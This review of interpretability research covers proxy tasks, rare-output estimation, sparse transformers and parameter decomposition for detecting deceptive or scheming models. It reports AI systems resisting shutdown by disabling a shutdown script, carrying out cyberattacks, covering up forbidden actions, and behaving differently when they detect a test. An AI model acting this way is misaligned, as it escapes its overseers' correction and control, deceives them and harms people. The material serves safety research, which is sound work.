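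Nanda argues that current tools miss some features and mislabel others, and that researchers have no known right answer to measure progress against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd heuristics and special cases alongside their cleaner mechanisms. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the cleaner part, but he isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways the tools can't read.

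Above all, he doubts that researchers can prove that something is absent from a model, and asks whether this would require understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of it. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that finding nothing reveals little. He does not expect interpretability or behavioural tests to make superintelligent systems highly reliable, which he loosely defines as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He makes a large exception for what vast numbers of AI researchers might achieve, which he can't predict.

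In the comments on the post, someone asked whether probes might do better, since one group had reported a deception detector that was 95 to 99 per cent accurate. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models.

Another commenter proposed that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part, and so avoid having to prove that nothing was hidden in the rest. This would work if they really understood that part and it was still useful on its own. But a reply pointed out that a reconstruction from sparse autoencoder features could carry hidden information in the exact strengths of the features. For instance, a "France" feature might have a strength of 3.1 in one context and 3.2 in another, and later layers might use the difference. Many heuristics that are sensible individually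 could also produce something unexpected together.

Knowing what to look for is also difficult. One commenter noted that a system could harm people while trying to help them, so a search for malicious intentions might find nothing. Another thought researchers might only need to know whether deception was increasing or decreasing between generations of AI, which would not require a complete list of mechanisms. But they would need a measure that a model could not lower just by hiding its deception better.

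Nanda still recommends using interpretability as one layer of protection among several, so that each can catch some of what the others miss. Suppose a probe misses 20 per cent of dangerous actions and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning misses 10 per cent. If their misses were independent, only 2 per cent of dangerous actions would get past both. If the probe missed everything that the monitor missed, the figure would be 10 per cent, the same as with the monitor alone.

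An imperfect tool is therefore most useful when it fails in different cases from the other safeguards. Nanda suggests using low-compute probes to decide when to run more compute-intensive checks, and using interpretability to improve behavioural tests, for example by changing whether a model detects that it is being tested. He also thinks such methods could help before superintelligence, when AI systems may already be dangerous but are probably easier to evaluate and control.

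### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Researchers may not need to explain every component if they can estimate how often a model would produce a dangerous output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea at the Alignment Research Center. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and gave them random text from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 tokens that the model rarely ranked first, with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs.

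Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to see most of these outputs even once. The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

#### Searching for inputs

In importance sampling, a program looks for inputs that make the target output more likely, then corrects for having favoured them. If p(x) is an input's normal probability and q(x) is its probability in the search, then

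probability of the output = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × success(x)

where the average is over inputs from the search, and success(x) is 1 if the model produces the target and 0 otherwise. An input that the search makes 1,000 times more likely therefore counts for only a thousandth as much.

#### Extrapolating from activations

The other main method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), collects activations just before the model's final matrix and splits each into two parts, a and b. One part lies along a direction chosen for its relevance to the target token, and the other contains the rest. QLD then combines every a with every b and counts how many combinations would produce the target, so it doesn't need to find an input that produces it.

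Suppose an output requires unusual values of both a and b, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. If a and b are independent, both unusual values occur together once in 100 million inputs. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain about 6.5 unusual values of each, but probably none on the same input. Pairing every sampled value of a with every sampled value of b gives about 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 would have both unusual values, so the estimate is correctly one in 100 million. If a and b are not independent, this estimate may be badly wrong.

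Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than QLD, and that both were more accurate than ordinary sampling. They remained interested in methods that use activations because some triggers are practically impossible to find. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a particular hash, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random.

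A model that behaves well in testing and badly in deployment could pose a similar problem. The researchers suggest looking for such a model by defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic action. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate, which might reduce the risk without finding the inputs that trigger the catastrophic action.

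#### What happened with the rarest outputs

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and data and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero, because none of its sampled inputs triggered them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using known probabilities for other tokens, which an auditor would not have. Without this adjustment, QLD was the strongest of the earlier methods, although it tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest outputs.

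Parulekar and Liu developed a method that estimates the probability of a rare output in stages. It generates activations from a distribution fitted to real ones and keeps those that bring the target token closest to ranking first. It then makes varied copies of these and repeats the selection until the target ranks first. If each stage keeps one activation in ten and the process takes eight stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million.

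When the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, because its errors were usually overestimates. Someone checking for catastrophic behaviour might therefore prefer QLD, since they would rather do more checking after a false alarm than risk deploying a model because of a false reassurance.

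These methods rely on an assumption about activations beyond the sample instead of an explanation of the model. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, most visibly on hexadecimal text, to a fitted distribution that did not match the real one at the extremes. A planted trigger could be even harder for these methods to handle if it produced activations far from any in the sample.

Both studies also considered only single tokens and small models. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of complete harmful replies by steering a model towards unsafe behaviour and correcting for the change. That method measures how often a model would respond harmfully to a given prompt, so it doesn't help find the prompts that lead to harmful replies.

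## Should researchers still aim for complete understanding?

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and Anthropic's team reported a similar shift in December 2026. Both now focus on safety problems that may be solvable with only a partial understanding of a model. Researchers at OpenAI and Goodfire have explained small language models in finer detail than before, by training networks with very few connections or by splitting the weights of ordinary networks into simpler pieces. Neither method has yet worked on a whole model close to the size of commercial ones.

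### Why Google DeepMind changed course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains the DeepMind team's decision. Under the team's new approach, a project starts from a goal that would help people prepare for very advanced AI, such as detecting a model that secretly works against its developers. Nobody can study future models directly, so the researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that should track progress towards the goal. If the project aims to explain something, the task can be as simple as predicting an intervention's effect and then checking it.

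Their experience with sparse autoencoders did much to change their minds. They spent much of 2024 on the method and measured progress by how accurately the features reconstructed activations. The reconstructions improved, but the team couldn't say how small the error needed to be, or what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. They learned more from practical tests. In one, detectors of harmful requests worked worse when they used features instead of raw activations. They still consider sparse autoencoders good at finding things nobody was looking for, but not good enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

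Their main example of success is Anthropic's use of a steering vector to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, and the vector raised it to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than this simple vector, although researchers had hoped the features would provide cleaner steering directions.

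The team also recommends trying methods that don't look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. This explanation may not cover other models, since another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

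Nanda and colleagues think that complete understanding is still far out of reach, that very advanced AI may arrive fairly soon, and that the most useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding. They don't claim that complete understanding is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. In an interview that Robert Wiblin summarised, Nanda was blunter, saying the most ambitious version of the field's goal was probably dead.

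### Anthropic's reasons

Lindsey describes a substantial shift at Anthropic over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into components and describing how those components interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

One reason is that developers may be losing their easiest way to monitor models, which is to read what the models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that read activations could make up for some of this loss.

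Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and how training might produce or prevent such behaviour. Answering these questions involves studying the model's internals, but it doesn't require a complete account of them, which would include unrelated abilities such as conjugating French verbs.

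The two teams differ over how to do this kind of research. DeepMind's team advises most researchers to limit open-ended exploration, often to about two weeks, and then look for a task that their findings help with. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. His team usually picks an interesting behaviour and tries many tools until it understands what is going on.

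### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's 2024 work on extracting features from GPT-4, defended the older goal of complete understanding in December 2025, speaking for himself, not the company. He argues that knowing a model's mechanism can settle questions that outside tests can't. For instance, an honest model and a scheming model that expects to be tested could give the same answers on every test. Gao compares outside testing to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each attempt yields a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading, while a proper debugger quickly exposes assumptions that the programmer didn't know were wrong.

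His other main argument is that understanding should carry over to new kinds of AI. People who know why a safety method works can judge whether it will still work after a change in design, or at least predict that it will fail. Researchers can't make that prediction for the steering vector in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, because nobody knows how the model recognises tests or how it uses that information.

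Gao accepts that complete understanding may be impossible. But he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it, since today's explanations all score zero on the strictest tests yet devised. He would start with small models, hoping that fully explaining GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an explainable GPT-2.

### Training a transformer with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with ordinary matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

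A neuron that could read from 2,000 entries in the residual stream would then read from an average of two. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons, because each extra neuron uses some of the few available connections.

#### Finding and testing the circuits

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The parts of these circuits are much smaller than attention heads. A node is one neuron, one entry in the vectors an attention head uses, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

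To choose the nodes, the researchers gave each one a switch, s, and ran the model with

activation used = s × x + (1 − s) × x̄

Here x is the node's real activation and x̄ is its average over the training text. When s = 1 the node works normally, and when s = 0 its activation is fixed at the average. The search adjusts the switches to lower both the model's loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. It stops at a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

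Gao and colleagues froze everything outside their circuit, including MLP neurons, at averages over ordinary code. When they instead froze only the circuit, the model did badly on the task. Wang and colleagues' test of the indirect-object circuit was less strict, because it left every MLP layer running and froze the other components outside the circuit at averages over similar sentences.

The sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end, where it determines which closing mark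 the model predicts.

#### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is high enough:

signal ≈ opening brackets / tokens so far

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives 0.2, while a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the model gets both right. But after 20 tokens the nested list also gives 0.1, and the model should mistake it for a flat one.

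The real model did make this mistake on long lists. The researchers could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment. Longer lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they may use a similar method. This is good evidence for Gao's claim that failures can be predicted from a mechanism, since the researchers used the circuit to work out which inputs would cause errors.

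#### What the simplicity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. For a given total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Increasing the total size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because there are more possible connections to select from during training. But researchers who trained such models had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to ever be as efficient as dense ones.

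Even in these small models, understanding is far from complete. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and explained each by hand in about a day. The six main nodes of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and another 59 nodes, which the explanation leaves out, have 1,217 more. Some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

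A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights, including ones outside known circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. This brings sparse models closer to being fully understood, but it also suggests that the same approach won't work directly on the dense models people use.

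Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to the one for single marks and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar experiment on whether to end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. These two simple edits to one four-layer model show that some information carries across, but not that the sparse model explains everything the dense one does. The researchers suggest training bridges only on important topics, such as deception, which would take less computation but would not explain the whole model.

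### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition tries to find simple parts in a dense model without retraining it. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe activations, which Goodfire compares to a model's thoughts. Parameter decomposition describes the weights, which are more like the code that produces them. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

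W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction, v, in its input and writes another, u, to its output. For example, a piece might respond to singular female subjects and write a signal that makes "her" more likely. A matrix can be split into such pieces in many ways, so the method searches for a split in which only a few pieces are needed on any one token.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested an earlier version of the method on toy models. The largest decomposition of a whole language model so far appears to be in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which used a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, which hold more than half of those parameters, and split the other 24 matrices into about 10,000 active pieces.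 Processing an average token required 205 of these pieces, or about 2 per cent.

#### Which pieces a token needs

A second network estimates the importance, g, of every piece on every token, from 0 to 1. The researchers then multiply each piece by a number m, where

g ≤ m ≤ 1

A piece with an importance of 1 must stay as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed. If the estimates are right, no permitted combination of changes should affect the model's output much.

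Testing combinations matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. If one raises the score of "Paris" by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both changes nothing, so a simple ablation would suggest that neither is needed. Removing only one would change the score and show that both are needed. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method, VPD, tries random ones and also searches for those that do the most damage.

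| Pieces in use | Loss per token | Training compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column compares each version with earlier stages of the model's training. With only the needed pieces, the model predicts about as well as it did 12 per cent of the way through training. It typically gives the correct token about 20 per cent less probability than the finished model. For GPT-4, replacing a single layer with sparse autoencoder features had an effect comparable to cutting training compute by 90 per cent. Doing this well with 24 matrices at once is therefore encouraging, although the models are too different for a direct comparison.

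The decomposition does worse when someone searches for harmful combinations of pieces to weaken. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions had almost nothing in common with the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack. But this result makes it hard to use the method to rule out hidden behaviour, because weakening the right combination of pieces it classes as unnecessary can still completely change what the model does.

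VPD helps explain attention, which the original attribution graphs did not. It found pieces of the model that span several attention heads and have recognisable roles, such as attending to the previous token. The researchers also edited the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions, which directly tested whether they knew what those weights did.

#### Will it work on large models?

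In a May 2026 announcement, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) recorded, the Goodfire team called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for use at scale. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), however, argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that VPD is hard to scale, partly because it evaluates pieces by their effect on the model's final output, which gives a weak training signal for matrices many layers earlier. Their method checks the output of each matrix directly and links every piece to a feature in the activations.

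They tested both methods by asking an AI judge to pick the odd one out of five passages, four that activated one piece and one that activated another. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, the judge succeeded 62 per cent of the time with their pieces and 20 per cent with VPD's, which is no better than guessing. They also decomposed one of the about 250 matrices in Qwen3-8B, containing around 0.2 per cent of the model's parameters. We can't infer much from this about whether the errors would stay manageable if someone decomposed all the matrices together.

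### What each side risks

A method can do well on a proxy task without achieving the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly admits that it should lie. If 95 per cent of the lies in a benchmark contained such an admission, the detector could catch 95 per cent of them and still miss every lie by a model that avoids admitting it. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the real goal, and to change the task when they find one. Barez and colleagues list this problem among the field's open questions.

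*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related objection. Interpretability methods take extra work, but researchers judge them against simpler methods that don't look inside the model. Projects survive this comparison if they improve a score, but those may not be the projects that reveal how the model works. The paper therefore argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

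This is overstated, because researchers can choose tasks that require understanding, such as Anthropic's auditing game. But such tasks are hard to design, since teams in that game could succeed without understanding the model, by finding revealing documents in the training data.

A commenter on the DeepMind team's post worried that researchers who must show results quickly may drop ideas that need ten years. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their work would change the world. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should pursue open-ended science, although they disagree among themselves about how many. They think too many researchers already prefer it because they find it more satisfying.

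The biggest risk of aiming for complete understanding is that it comes too late. Amodei hoped that researchers would understand AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. A full explanation of a four-layer model would not achieve that if companies had already deployed dangerous systems with a hundred layers. It also isn't clear that anyone could use a full explanation, because to be certain of even one answer, they would need a reason to think that nothing else in the model could change it. This problem arises in practice because models can have backup heads, which take over when other attention heads are disabled.

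Gao and colleagues acknowledge a more basic risk that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, more time and money would produce longer explanations, but not ones people could follow.

### Six research orientations

Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations by their goals, assumptions and trade-offs, although the dispute is often presented as a choice between two programmes. The table lists example studies that fit each orientation.

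| Orientation | Main aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve safety problems, using proxy tasks to measure progress | Suppressing a model's recognition of tests |
| Ambitious | Explain a model's mechanisms completely | Weight-sparse transformers |
| Developmental | Describe how models learn | Tracking when induction heads form |
| Across time | Find what caused a behaviour | Tracing replies in the wrong language to faulty training examples |
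| Introspective | Have models interpret themselves | Asking a model to rate its own sycophancy |
| Automated | Use programs and AI models to do more of the analysis | Agents that explain circuits |

These approaches can support one another. An automated search could find the components that matter in an incident, and a study of training could reveal where they came from, without anyone explaining the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues suspect that a lack of simple parts to describe is holding automation back, so progress on sparse circuits might make AI agents more useful to pragmatic researchers.

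Some researchers reject the choice between the two main programmes. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each gets something important right and misses something, and credits the pragmatic one with testing its ideas against real behaviour and data. Companies can also back more than one approach. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI, where Gao works, has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was especially interested in Cammarata's work.

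### Disagreements about facts, time and priorities

Experiments could settle several of the disagreements. Researchers don't know whether large dense models use the same mechanisms as small sparse ones. The mistakes with long lists are a promising sign that they do, and using sparse circuits to predict unexpected failures in much larger models would be a stronger test. Researchers also don't know whether parameter decomposition will work on a whole model with billions of parameters, but a team with enough computing power could try it.

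The pragmatic programme also depends on its methods continuing to work when developers change how they train models, and nobody has established that they do. If they stop working whenever training changes, Gao's argument about carrying knowledge over becomes much stronger. Researchers could test this by fixing a method in advance, such as a recipe for building a steering vector, and measuring how well it works on each new generation of models without adjustments.

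Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about how networks work. Suppose that complete understanding would take eight years, would have a 20 per cent chance of success, and would be worth ten times as much as the pragmatic work that the same people could do instead. If it is useful only when it arrives before dangerous AI does, its expected value relative to the pragmatic work is

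0.2 × 10 × chance of having eight years = 2 × chance of having eight years

A researcher who sees a 70 per cent chance of having eight years gets an expected value of 1.4 from the ambitious programme and should prefer it, while one who sees a 20 per cent chance gets 0.4 and should prefer the pragmatic programme. Whether there will be enough time is partly a factual question, but researchers have to choose what to work on before they can know the answer. The chance of having enough time also depends on how much of the research AI agents can take over, since a programme that takes people eight years might take agents two.

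The value of ten depends partly on priorities. It would be higher for someone who cares most about ruling out hidden goals in future systems, and lower for someone who has to explain last week's cyberattack. Even people who agree on all these numbers might want researchers to make different choices, because a tenth team working on steering vectors would probably add less than the first team to decompose a large model.
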